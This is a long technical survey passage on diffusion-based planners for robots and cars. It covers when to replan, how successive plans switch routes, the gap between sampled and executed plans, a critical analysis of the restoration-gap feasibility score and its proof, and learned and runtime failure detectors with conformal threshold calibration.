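A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop, so it may not have time to replace a bad plan. Suppose its plan goes straight through an obstacle 40 m ahead and there is no room to swerve. The car has a third of a second before it must brake. If it replans every 0.1 s, it has three more chances to sample a plan that brakes in time. If it replans every 0.5 s, it is 30 m from the obstacle when it next plans, and every feasible plan now ends in a collision. The sampler takes this state as its fixed start and returns a plan anyway. A tester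 who examined only this second plan would blame it for a collision that was already unavoidable because the car had followed the first plan.

Replanning also doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) reports that in mazes from the newer OGBench benchmark, Diffuser with replanning did no better than Diffuser with a single plan. This may be because the start has barely changed when the planner samples again, so the new plan is likely to have the same fault. Bad plans also seem to cluster in certain start-goal pairs, which is consistent with this explanation.

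### When to replan

Replanning at every step is slow with a diffusion model, and replanning at fixed intervals can come too late. A simple alternative is to replan when the robot is too far from its planned state. But this check can miss problems because, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a robot can be exactly where it should be when the door ahead is locked.

The RDM planner therefore replaces planned states with observed ones and uses the diffusion model to estimate how likely the resulting plan is. If the plan has become somewhat unlikely, RDM adds some noise to it and denoises it again, which keeps much of the old plan. If it has become very unlikely, RDM starts again from pure noise.

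RDM scored 185.3 in the large Maze2D maze, against 123.0 for Diffuser. Diffuser planned only once, so some of the gain may come from replanning at all rather than from choosing when to replan. A fairer test used a simulated hopper with random disturbances and gave every method the same total number of denoising steps. The likelihood rule did best, and replanning based on distance also beat replanning at fixed intervals.

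Repairing an old plan by noising and denoising it can leave its fault in place. In one maze example, the plan still hit the wall after 40 steps of this but avoided it after 80. In another, 80 steps weren't enough, and only a new plan generated from scratch in 256 steps was feasible. Zhou and colleagues also found that their likelihood rule missed some failures.

Later planners use other triggers for replanning. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) proposes replanning when the observed state is improbable given the planned one, or when the value estimates of the old and new plans disagree. Sun and colleagues replan when the robot is too far from its current waypoint or has used up enough of the plan, up to ten times in most of their environments. A success under this rule may therefore have taken eleven plans, so it is weak evidence that the first one was feasible.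 A distance rule also triggers replanning only after the robot has left the plan, which is acceptable for a ball resting against a wall but may be too late for a car.

A trigger can get too much credit, because a rule that replans more often will usually do better for that reason alone. In their pushing task, Zhang and colleagues solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks by replanning at every step, compared with 16.8 by replanning every four steps. They then compared four triggers with random replanning at the same overall rate, and with schedules that the same trigger had produced on other tasks. At the thresholds fixed in advance, no trigger clearly solved more tasks than random replanning. Some did at lower thresholds, but none clearly beat the schedules from other tasks. Most of the advantage seems to come from replanning early in the episode, whatever the robot observes.

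Zhang and colleagues' result may not carry over to diffusion planners. The hopper test had no random-timing control, so it can't show how much of RDM's advantage came from choosing the right moments.

The pushing study also suggests that when more frequent replanning fixes a failure, the old plan was not necessarily out of date. It may have been a poor plan that a longer search would have improved. When the planner replanned every four steps but searched four times as long each time, it solved 34.2 tasks, about as many as when it replanned at every step. The researchers added this comparison after seeing other results.

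### Successive plans that switch routes

A robot can collide even though every plan it samples is feasible. Suppose it is walking towards a pillar, and its successive plans alternate between passing on the left and passing on the right. The robot executes only the start of each plan and walks into the pillar.

Wang and colleagues saw this with *SanD-Planner*, mostly near symmetrical obstacles. The planner sampled several candidates at each step and picked the best without regard to its previous choice. When they added the previous plan's heading to the model's inputs, the average success rate in two cluttered scenes rose from 86% to 93%.

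Another remedy is to start from the old plan instead of from pure noise. The program drops the step that the robot has just executed, adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises the result. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, work out how often this changes the route. Let ν be the share of the model's plans that pass on the left, and V the variance, across noised plans, of the probability that the clean plan passes on the left. If the old plan is itself a typical sample and denoising is exact, then

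$$\Pr(\text{switch}) = 2\nu(1-\nu)-2V$$

Adding enough noise to the old plan erases all trace of its route, so V is 0 and, with ν = 0.5, half of all new plans switch sides. With little noise, the route remains recognisable, V approaches 0.25 and switching almost stops. In three test situations with well-separated routes, plans that started from a moderately noised old plan switched sides at most 3% as often as plans generated from scratch.

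Keeping a plan is also risky, because the plan may be bad. Simsir and colleagues tested this on a robot arm whose tip has to cross a field of pillars, with extra forbidden regions that were not in the training data. The table shows how often the arm reached the goal without a violation.

| Plans per step | Success without a violation |
|---|---|
| 16 fresh plans | 35% |
| 1 kept plan | 6% |
| 16 kept plans | 99% |

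A single kept plan tends to stay on its route even if that route is blocked. If the program keeps 16 plans, it can drop the blocked ones and keep a good route that fresh sampling would rarely find. If only 1% of the model's plans take a route, the program needs 69 fresh samples for a 50% chance of finding it.

Favoring the previous plan can also slow a planner's response to danger. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated driving. With no preference for the previous plan, the planner switched plans in 13.6% of cases and took 0.16 s to respond to a hazard. A fixed preference reduced switching to 8.8% but increased the response time to 0.31 s. A learned preference, which weakens when the previous plan starts to look risky, reduced switching to 7.3% with a response time of 0.18 s.

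### When a better plan was available

A run can also fail because the planner sampled a good plan and executed another. Pei and colleagues call the resulting loss the sample-to-execution gap. If J is the score that a plan earns when a simulator executes it, then

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k J(\tau^{(k)})-J(\tau^{\text{executed}})\Big]$$

The maximum is over all the candidates sampled at one planning moment, and the average is over many such moments. Measuring the gap involved copying the simulator's state at each planning moment and executing every candidate from that state for eight seconds without replanning. The score covers collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and other factors. Because the gap depends on how each candidate turns out, it can only be calculated afterwards and can't guide the car as it drives.

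One study used nuPlan, a driving benchmark in which other road users either follow their recorded paths or react to the car. It first improved the candidate generator and left the imitation-based selector unchanged. The best candidate's average score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the executed plan's score fell from 89.82 to 89.64, so the gap between them grew from 0.51 to 1.72. The drop in the executed score was small, but it occurred in all five training runs.

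The full planner, ExecDiffuser, also has a learned selector. It first rejects candidates that leave the road or are about to collide, then ranks the rest using the scene and the previous plan. With the final generator, this selector reduced the gap from 2.50 to 0.62 and picked the best candidate 86.6% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the imitation-based selector. Across six nuPlan settings, ExecDiffuser averaged 85.62, compared with 81.60 for Diffusion Planner and 84.31 for FlowDrive, two earlier planners retrained under the same conditions. On InterPlan, which has more difficult interactions, ExecDiffuser scored 38.35, Diffusion Planner 24.71 and FlowDrive 36.96. ExecDiffuser also scored 92.6 on NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, 1.4 points above the published result for DiffusionDriveV2.

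Executing a candidate plan for eight seconds is unrealistic for a planner that replans ten times a second, and replanning might have corrected a poor choice. In a direct test of this, the car executed only the beginning of the selected plan, and the full planner then took over for the rest of the eight seconds.

| Time before replanning resumes | Score, imitation / learned selector | Collisions | Recovery |
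|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 86.44 / 86.95 | 0.31% / 0.19% | 84.7% / 87.8% |
| 1 s | 86.05 / 86.96 | 0.39% / 0.18% | 82.9% / 88.3% |
| 2 s | 85.41 / 86.83 | 0.51% / 0.21% | 79.8% / 87.1% |
| 4 s | 84.62 / 86.52 | 0.68% / 0.26% | 75.4% / 85.9% |

Following a worse plan for just half a second left a difference that the same planner did not remove in 7.5 s of replanning. After four seconds of the worse plan, the difference was 0.39 points when driving straight ahead and 2.04 in turns across traffic. The difference grows down the table partly because the test leaves less time to recover after a longer forced start.

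The recovery rates cover every situation in which at least one of the compared starts led to trouble, such as a near-collision or falling well behind on the route. A start that never led to trouble also counts as a recovery if the last three seconds went well, so the learned selector's higher rate partly reflects avoiding trouble rather than recovering from it.

The gap between the best candidate's score and the executed plan's score measures selection, so it can be zero even when every candidate is bad. For example, it is zero if a planner samples eight plans and all of them end in the same crash with a score of 0. It is also always zero when there is only one candidate. On one set of nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, ExecDiffuser scored 81.46 with one candidate and 87.11 when it chose among two to eight.

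The average also leaves out moments when the filter rejects every candidate and the car falls back on a fixed braking manoeuvre. Pei and colleagues report these cases separately, at 0.68% of planning moments with the full generator and 2.17% with a less developed version. Anyone using the gap to diagnose failures also needs the fallback rate and the best candidate's score, since a planner could otherwise appear to choose well when all its candidates were poor.

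## Scoring a plan by adding noise and restoring it: the restoration gap

The checks described so far need the dynamics, a map, or a simulator in addition to the planner. At NeurIPS 2023, Lee and colleagues presented the restoration gap, a score that needs only the plan and the diffusion model that produced it. It seems to be the first metric for identifying single infeasible plans from a diffusion planner without anyone writing down the constraints. To compute it, a program adds noise to a finished plan, uses the model to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original plan.

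The hypothesis is that a model trained on feasible runs will restore a feasible plan to roughly where it was, because it can rebuild the plan from pieces that appear in those runs. A plan through a wall contains a piece that appears in none of them, so denoising should move the plan elsewhere, such as around the wall.

### Computing the gap

1. The program adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every entry of the plan τ.
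2. It runs the planner's usual denoising from that noise level down to zero.
3. It measures the straight-line distance between the original and the restored plan, over all entries at once.
4. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the distances.

$$\text{gap}_{\hat t}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|\tau-\text{restore}_{\hat t}(\tau+\sigma_{\hat t}\,\epsilon)\big\|_2$$

The parameter t̂, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added to the plan. A plan counts as infeasible if its restoration gap exceeds a threshold b.

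This formula adds noise without shrinking the plan, unlike Diffuser's mixture of √α·τ and √(1−α)·ε. The two conventions match if σ = √((1−α)/α). Lee and colleagues chose t̂ = 0.9, where the widely used cosine schedule gives an α of about 0.024 and a σ of about 6.4. If every entry of the plan lies between −1 and 1, the noise's standard deviation is more than three times the full range of a position. Noise this large largely hides everything except features that extend over many time steps, such as which corridors the plan uses.

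The score is also expensive. The table assumes that a restoration takes 90% of the denoising steps of a new plan.

| Task | Denoising steps for a new plan | Restorations per score | Network evaluations per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, large | 256 | 10 | about 2,300 |
| Locomotion | 20 | 64 | about 1,150 |
| Block stacking | 1,000 | 5 | 4,500 |

Scoring one plan in the large maze therefore takes about nine times as much computation as sampling it.

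### How much noise to add

Lee and colleagues also tried t̂ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the large maze. Among the 10% of plans with the largest gaps, the link between a large gap and a low return held at every value of t̂ and was strongest at 0.9.

To see why the noise level matters, suppose the log holds two equally common routes, one on each side of a rock, and the model has the exact score. D is the distance between the two routes over the whole plan. A plan midway between them goes through the rock, and denoising turns it into one route or the other, so its gap is always D/2. A plan that follows one of the recorded routes either comes back unchanged or switches sides, so its gap is D times the chance of switching.

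| Noise σ | Gap of a recorded route | Gap of the plan through the rock |
|---|---|---|
| D/4 | 0.03 D | 0.50 D |
| D/2 | 0.22 D | 0.50 D |
| D | 0.40 D | 0.50 D |
| 4D | 0.49 D | 0.50 D |

Feasible plans are easy to tell apart from plans through the rock when the noise is weak. Strong noise makes the restored plan close to a random pick from the two routes, so a feasible plan scores as badly as one through the rock.

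Whether σ = 6.4 is too strong depends on how much the routes differ. Two routes through different corridors can differ for hundreds of steps, which makes D large. Two routes around a thin post might differ by only 0.2 in one coordinate for 20 steps. D is then 0.9, and σ is about seven times as large. If models mostly blend routes that lie close together, as in the experiments on Gaussians, strong noise could hide a common fault.

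Weak noise has a different drawback when a trained network replaces the exact score. The network produced the plan through the rock because its score barely pushes samples out of that region, so after a little noise the network may put the plan back in the same place. This seems to have happened in Zhou and colleagues' maze examples.

### The evidence from one maze

Lee and colleagues tested the metric on Diffuser plans sampled in the large Maze2D maze. They classed plans that cross a wall as artifacts and the rest as normal. The artifacts tended to have larger gaps. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell how many artifacts a given threshold would catch or how many normal plans it would reject.

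The restoration gap was compared with three other metrics. Two of these come from image generation and use a set of recorded samples, here 30,000. Both centre a sphere on each sample, with a radius equal to the distance to its third-nearest neighbour. The realism score of a plan is the largest ratio of a sphere's radius to the plan's distance from its centre, so it is high when the plan is close to a recorded sample relative to the spacing of samples in that region. The rarity score is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the plan, which is large where recorded samples are sparse. A plan outside every sphere has no rarity score, which is a drawback when testing for plans unlike any recorded sample.

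The third is a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones. It separated the two groups less well than the gap did, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its focus on local transitions rather than the plan's overall structure. It is strange to count that focus against a feasibility check, since one bad transition is enough to make a plan infeasible. The training labels may be a bigger problem. A feasible plan from Diffuser is labelled "generated", so the discriminator learns to reject it along with the infeasible ones.

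A second test used return instead of wall crossings. The researchers ranked plans by each metric and measured the return of the top K%. Return fell more clearly with a rising restoration gap than with a rising rarity score or negated realism score. This is decent evidence that the gap identifies poor plans, but a feasible plan with a long, unusual detour would also have a large gap and a low return.

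Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only Maze2D, where a wall crossing is easy to define, and they name block stacking as a task for future work. For the half-cheetah and the blocks, they show only selected pictures and do not count how many faulty plans had small gaps.

### Predicting the gap with a network

Since the gap is slow to compute, Lee and colleagues trained a second network, the gap predictor, to estimate it in a single evaluation. They generated 500,000 plans with Diffuser, computed the gap of each, and trained the predictor to estimate these gaps from noised copies of the plans. The predictor's first layers are a frozen copy of Diffuser's. They also use the predictor's gradient to steer sampling towards plans with small gaps.

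The training target appears to differ between the paper and the code. In the paper's loss, the target is the gap of the noised plan. Lee and colleagues' code computes one gap for each stored plan before training starts, which suggests that the predictor sees a noised plan but learns the gap of the clean original. A reimplementation should use one version consistently.

Generating the plans took 30 to 50 hours on one graphics card, and training took another 5 to 8 hours. It is unclear whether the 30 to 50 hours include restoring the plans, which for the large maze takes about nine times as many network evaluations as generating them.

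A low predicted gap can mean either that the plan's real gap is low or that the predictor is wrong. The predictor is more likely to be wrong about plans unlike the 500,000 it was trained on, such as those from another planner. The paper measures the predictor's effect on return but not its accuracy. A user could check the accuracy by computing the real gap for a few hundred new plans and comparing it with the predictions.

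The predictor can also help locate a fault in a plan when combined with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input to highlight the entries where a small change would most affect the predicted gap. For their main results, Lee and colleagues used more elaborate methods: Grad-CAM for the maze and the blocks, and DeepLIFT for locomotion.

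In the published maps, the marked transitions in Maze2D are wall crossings and abrupt turns. In one block-stacking plan, the map marks the moment the arm knocks over the tower while placing the last block. In successful plans, ordinary picking and stacking movements are unmarked.

These are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the marked steps contain the fault. In a maze, this would be easy to measure by counting the wall crossings that fall within the most strongly marked steps. The maps may also be better at marking a stretch of the plan than a single step. When Lee and colleagues steer with the predictor, they penalise maps with isolated peaks because a large gap usually comes from a sequence of transitions, though a jump like the cart's would be an exception. For diagnosis, the map is best used to suggest where to compute the one-step residual first.

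### What Proposition 1 proves

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the threshold rule. Proposition 1 states that, under certain conditions, the rule flags few normal plans and misses few artifacts. The bound depends on d, the number of entries in the plan, and on an error level δ that the user chooses. Both enter through one quantity:

$$K=\sqrt d+\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

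The first premise is that the score has length at most C at every normal plan and at least C + Δ at every artifact. The second is that this difference is large enough. The conclusion is that a suitable threshold then keeps both error rates at or below 2δ:

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac{2K}{\sigma},\qquad b\ \ge\ \sigma\,(C\sigma+K)$$

For the large maze, d = 2,304, and setting δ = 0.05 gives K = 97.8. The guarantee therefore requires the score lengths of artifacts and normal plans to differ by at least 195.5/σ, and it limits the error rates to at most 10%.

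The proof splits the difference between the original and the restored plan into three parts: the initial noise that the program adds, the pushes from the score during denoising, and the fresh noise that the sampler adds during denoising. The initial noise has an average length of at most 48σ. The fresh noise is shorter than 49.8σ with at least 95% probability. The pushes add up to at most Cσ² for a normal plan and, according to the proof, at least (C + Δ)σ² for an artifact. A normal plan's gap is then at most Cσ² + 97.8σ, and an artifact's is at least (C + Δ)σ² − 97.8σ. The two ranges stop overlapping once Δ reaches 195.5/σ.

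The proposition's first premise is that artifacts have much larger scores than normal plans, which is close to what the proposition is meant to prove. The argument doesn't depend on walls, motor limits or the dynamics, so it would apply equally well to any other two groups of plans with this difference.

The proof itself has three gaps:

- The premise limits the score at the plans themselves, but the proof applies the limits along the whole restoring path. The noised plans on that path belong to neither group. At a noised plan, the score mostly points back along the added noise and largely cancels it, whereas the proof adds the lengths of the two as if they were unrelated.
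- The lower bound for artifacts assumes that long pushes add up to a long total. A push of length 5 to the left followed by one of length 5 to the right adds up to zero.
- The condition on b has no upper limit. A threshold of a million satisfies it, flags nothing and misses every artifact. The argument supports only thresholds up to (C + Δ)σ² − 97.8σ.

If all entries lie between −1 and 1, the rule also never flags a plan when σ is 1 or more. Two such plans can differ by at most 2√2304 = 96, so the gap can never exceed the threshold, which is at least 97.8σ.

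The first premise also fails at this noise level. The exact score at a plan x is (m − x)/σ², where m is the average of the clean plans that could have produced x when noise was added. Its length is at most 96/σ², so two score lengths can differ by 195.5/σ only if σ is below about 0.5. At σ = 6.4, they would have to differ by 30.5, but neither can exceed 2.3.

Lee and colleagues argue that stronger noise makes their condition easier to meet, because the required difference shrinks as 1/σ. But the largest possible score shrinks faster, as 1/σ². The proposition therefore doesn't support their choice of t̂ = 0.9, which is based on the experiments in Maze2D.

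### Familiar plans and feasible plans

A later variant makes it easier to see what a small gap means. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, replace the full denoising run with a single step. The network predicts the noise once, the program subtracts it, and the score is the squared distance from the original plan. Working this out gives

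$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{recon}}(\tau)=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$$

which is the training loss for that one plan, multiplied by a constant. Like that loss, the score ignores the dynamics and the walls. It is small where the network predicts noise well.

The paper also relates the errors to the model's probability density p_θ. With suitable weights, their sum over all noise levels is an upper bound on −log p_θ(τ). Small errors at every level therefore mean that the model assigns the plan a high density, but a large error doesn't prove that the density is low. The restoration gap uses only one noise level, so it is a rougher indication of the density.

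For the full restoration gap, the two routes around the rock show the same dependence on probability. Let route A make up a share p_A of the plans and route B a share p_B. Noising and denoising with an exact score leaves these shares unchanged, so as many plans must switch from A to B as from B to A. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{gap}(A)}{\text{gap}(B)}=\frac{p_B}{p_A}$$

If one recorded run in a hundred takes route A and the rest take route B, a plan along A has 99 times the gap of a plan along B, although both are feasible. The ratio is the same at every noise level, so adjusting t̂ can't remove the difference.

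*DUO* (2026) tested a score that combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal activity is, using Diffuser models trained for the D4RL tasks. The score was meant to detect trajectories from a different kind of behaviour than the model's training data. It separated random behaviour almost perfectly, with AUROC values between 0.997 and 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All of the random trajectories came from the simulator and were therefore feasible, so the same score used as a feasibility check would have wrongly rejected them. Because the score combines two signals, the result doesn't show how much the reconstruction error contributed.

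The restoration gap can also miss an infeasible plan if the model has learned to restore the plan's artifact. In the formula, the gap depends on how often the model produces each route. Suppose that for some start and goal, 80% of its samples take a shortcut through a wall and 20% go round. If the network's score matches this distribution, the plan through the wall has a quarter of the gap of the feasible one, and a threshold between them accepts the plan through the wall and rejects the feasible one. Diffuser's bad plans seem to concentrate in certain start-goal pairs, so the gap may be least reliable for the pairs where it is most needed. Faults in the training data have the same effect. For example, a model trained on a gallop with feet below the ground would restore the sunken feet.

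A third difficulty is that small local faults barely change the gap, because it is computed over every entry of the plan at once. If restored plans normally differ from the original by about 0.1 in each of the 768 position entries, the distance is already 2.77. An additional jump of 0.5 in a single entry raises it to 2.82, less than 2% more, even if the restoration removes the jump completely.

Lee, Luo and colleagues experimented with sequences of 12 numbers in which valid values lie near −1 or +1. Forcing one interior number to 0, between the two modes, raised the average reconstruction error only from 0.32 to 0.34. Forcing it to 2, beyond both modes, raised it to 0.42. The comparison is imperfect because about 73% of the sequences were already invalid without any forced value.

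### Later tests

Other researchers have used the restoration gap or similar scores, but mostly haven't tested whether they detect infeasible plans. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows a maze example in which 5 of 64 Diffuser plans cross a wall. Its experiments include a planner that uses the gap for steering, but compare it with other planners by return, so the results don't show which plans the gap would have flagged.

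*Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) applies a related score to states instead of plans. The program samples several plans starting from a robot hand's current state, adds noise at three levels, and measures how well the model denoises them. If the average likelihood is below a threshold, the hand needs to recover before continuing the task. A low value means that the model is unlikely to plan well from that state, whether or not any particular plan is feasible.

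Lee, Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the one-step version. They sampled 100 plans in each of two giant mazes from a planner that joins overlapping short pieces, and checked which plans crossed a wall. They compared the reconstruction error with a simpler measure, overlap consistency, which is how much neighbouring pieces disagree about the states they share.

| Maze | Reconstruction error (AUROC) | Overlap consistency (AUROC) | Both combined (AUROC) |
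|---|---|---|---|
| Giant AntMaze | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Giant PointMaze | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The reconstruction error clearly helps predict wall crossings, but the simpler check did better in both mazes, and adding the reconstruction error to it didn't help. With 100 plans per maze, each figure could be off by nearly 0.1. The figures also don't apply directly to the original restoration gap, which uses the full denoising run, stronger noise and unsquared distances. Overlap consistency can't be computed for a planner like Diffuser, which generates the whole plan as one piece.

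The researchers also sorted the plans by the combined score and counted the valid ones in each fifth. In both mazes, 19 of the 20 best-scoring plans were valid. A user who accepted only those 20 would execute few plans that pass through walls, but would reject 22 of the 41 valid plans in the AntMaze and 33 of the 52 in the PointMaze. That may be acceptable when sampling another plan takes little compute, but it is a problem if valid plans are scarce.

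Rankings based on such scores can also change from one run to the next. Lee, Luo and colleagues scored batches of 20 candidates twice, with different random noise each time. When the planner worked with ordinary states, 70% of the top two candidates stayed in the top two. When it worked with compressed camera images, only 40% did, compared with the 10% expected from random ranking. Averaging over more noise samples should make the ranking steadier. Ten samples cut the random error to about a third but take ten times the computation. Averaging can't correct a plan's score if the model restores the same fault every time.

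## Other learned detectors, and how to test any detector

The restoration gap evaluates a plan with the same diffusion model that produced it, so it can miss errors in the plan that come from errors in the model. SAGE and learned viability filters avoid this by training a separate network. Variance late in sampling still depends on the diffusion model, but it takes almost no computation.

### Predicting the next state

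SAGE (Self-supervised Action Gating with Energies) is the score Lu and colleagues used in their Maze2D test with 500 candidates. It measures how far the first few planned states are from the predictions of a learned dynamics model. Training needs only recorded runs and has two stages.

The first stage trains an encoder, a network that turns a state into a vector z of 256 numbers. The program takes 16 consecutive states from the log, blanks out some of their entries and some whole time steps, and trains the encoder and a helper network to predict the vectors of states up to five steps later. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every state the same vector, so an extra loss term penalises that.

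The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a predictor f_η to compute the next vector from the current vector and the action. The loss covers predictions one and four steps ahead. It also penalises the predictor for staying accurate when the program swaps in actions from other runs, because the predictor would then be ignoring the actions.

The energy of a plan is the average prediction error over its first K transitions:

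$$E(\tau)=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|f_\eta(z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\big\|_1$$

This detector computes a one-step residual using a learned model instead of the simulator. If the planner generates only states, an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions.

Lu and colleagues set K = 10, a keep-rate of 0.8 and a penalty weight λ of 0.1 for every task. With 50 candidates, the planner discards the 10 with the highest energy E, then picks the remaining plan with the highest J − λE, where J is the plan's estimated value. This makes each decision about 7% slower. Performance could drop with K at 20 or more, because prediction errors build up and averaging hides brief faults.

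The keep-rate is a fixed fraction, so SAGE discards 10 of the 50 candidates whether none or all of them are infeasible. If 15 are infeasible, at least five remain, and only the small penalty λE counts against them in the final choice.

### Predicting whether a plan will end well

A plan can have low energy and still lead to a dead end, like the braking car that could no longer stop in time. Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*, trained a network to predict this kind of failure for a simulated humanoid. Their diffusion planner proposes the next four footsteps, and a separate controller moves the joints. The filter estimates how long the humanoid will stay upright if it starts on plan p from state s, with a reward r of 1 for each footstep without a fall:

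$$VF(s,p)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\big]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount γ makes later footsteps count less. With γ = 0.75, the value used for training on recorded data, the maximum score is 4. A humanoid that takes n footsteps and then falls scores 4(1 − 0.75ⁿ), which is more than 95% of the maximum after 11 footsteps. A high score therefore means the humanoid should last for about 11 footsteps, which is a much weaker claim than that it will stay upright forever.

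The diffusion planner trains only on successful plans, but the filter also learns from falls. One version of the filter learns offline from humanoids following pre-generated footsteps. The other learns online from humanoids following the diffusion planner's own plans, and assumes the humanoid will switch to the best of a new set of plans after each footstep. Ioannidis and colleagues tested both versions on hurdles visible to the filter but not to the planner, with 100 episodes per setting.

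| Hurdle height | Planner alone | With offline filter | With online filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 52% | 93% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 26% | 85% | 96% |
| 35 cm | 13% | 70% | 83% |

Part of this gain comes from giving the filter the hurdles' positions. A fairer test compared the online filter with guidance that also received the obstacle's position. The humanoid got around large cylinders in 99% of episodes with the filter and in 63–67% with guidance.

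These figures are success rates for the planner, filter and controller together, so they don't measure how often the filter misjudges a plan. A low score can also mean that a plan is too hard for this controller. The filter needs examples of failure, which are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on a real humanoid.

### Variance late in sampling

At each denoising step, the network's noise estimate implies a guess at the finished sample. Aithal and colleagues found that this guess soon settles for valid samples but keeps moving for samples that end up between modes. Their score is the variance of the guesses x̂ over a window of n steps:

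$$\text{Hal}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat x^{(i)}-\bar x\big)^2$$

Here x̄ is the average guess in the window. On synthetic data, a threshold on this score removed over 95% of the faulty samples and kept about 96% of the valid ones. On images of hands, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the valid ones.

Aithal and colleagues did not test the score on plans. Doing so would first require labelled examples to find the right window of steps, which was the last 15 or 20 for points from Gaussians but much earlier for images of simple shapes. The score may also miss a route through a wall if the planner settled on that route early. With a deterministic sampler, a sample stuck between two modes hardly moves, so its variance could also be low.

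### Watching the run instead of the plan

Many recent detectors score a run while the robot executes it. Most are designed for policies that generate only actions, so there are no planned states to check.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if two scores are both high over a recent stretch of the run. The first score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and its copying error grows on images unlike those. For the second score, the program samples many short action sequences, and FIPER measures how widely they scatter. It uses entropy instead of variance because a robot that could equally well grasp one of two objects produces two tight clusters, which have a large variance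 but a low entropy. Across five tasks, the average of FIPER's detection rate and its pass rate for successful runs was 78%, against 69% for the best earlier method.

Other detectors work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) adds small random changes to such a model's weights and measures how much its actions change. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the model's internal activity. It uses only the part of each failed run before the failure, so that the network learns what precedes a failure rather than what follows it.

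None of these detectors can say whether the robot is failing because of an infeasible plan, a weak controller or a changed scene.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. Conformal calibration bases it on N successful runs that played no part in training the detector. The tester notes the highest score in each run, sorts these N numbers and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms:

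$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

With 50 runs and δ = 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of the runs' highest scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This requires the 51 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

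With only 10 runs, the rule can't support a false-alarm rate below 1/11 (about 9.1%), because k would then be 11 and there is no eleventh score. Römer and colleagues used 10 successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%. The rule supports only the 10% target with that many runs.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, since it uses only successful runs. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly. Römer and colleagues say this plainly about FIPER, and their comparison of thresholds shows how much it matters:

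| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes passed | Guarantee on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, changes over time | 72% | 84% | Yes |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | Yes |
| Separate quantile at each time step | 91% | 65% | No |

FIPER's main results use the last of these, which raises a false alarm in about a third of successful runs. Even the two conformal thresholds passed less than 94.5% of successful runs, the average rate their targets imply. This is probably because many test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover.

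The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester could have collected. With 50 runs and a 10% target, about 43% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and about 11% give one above 15%. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of experiments on familiar tasks. Variation between calibration sets helps explain this shortfall and could account for most of it, though they present it as a false sense of safety.

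They calibrate their own detector on both failed and successful runs with Learn-then-Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The method searches for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another. It returns no threshold if none qualifies, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. Whenever it did return one, both limits held on familiar tasks.

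The same approach works for plans, with feasible plans in place of successful runs. Infeasible plans are easy to collect in a simulator, so the tester can also calibrate a limit on misses. However, the calibration plans must come from the same selection process as the plans the detector will check. If the detector checks only the plan with the highest estimated value out of 50, a threshold calibrated on random samples carries no guarantee.

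### When conditions or behaviour change

In Podolinsky and colleagues' test, the standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments on tasks new to the detector, while Learn-then-Test did so in 40–86%. This comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test because it excludes the experiments in which that method gave no threshold, which were probably the hardest.

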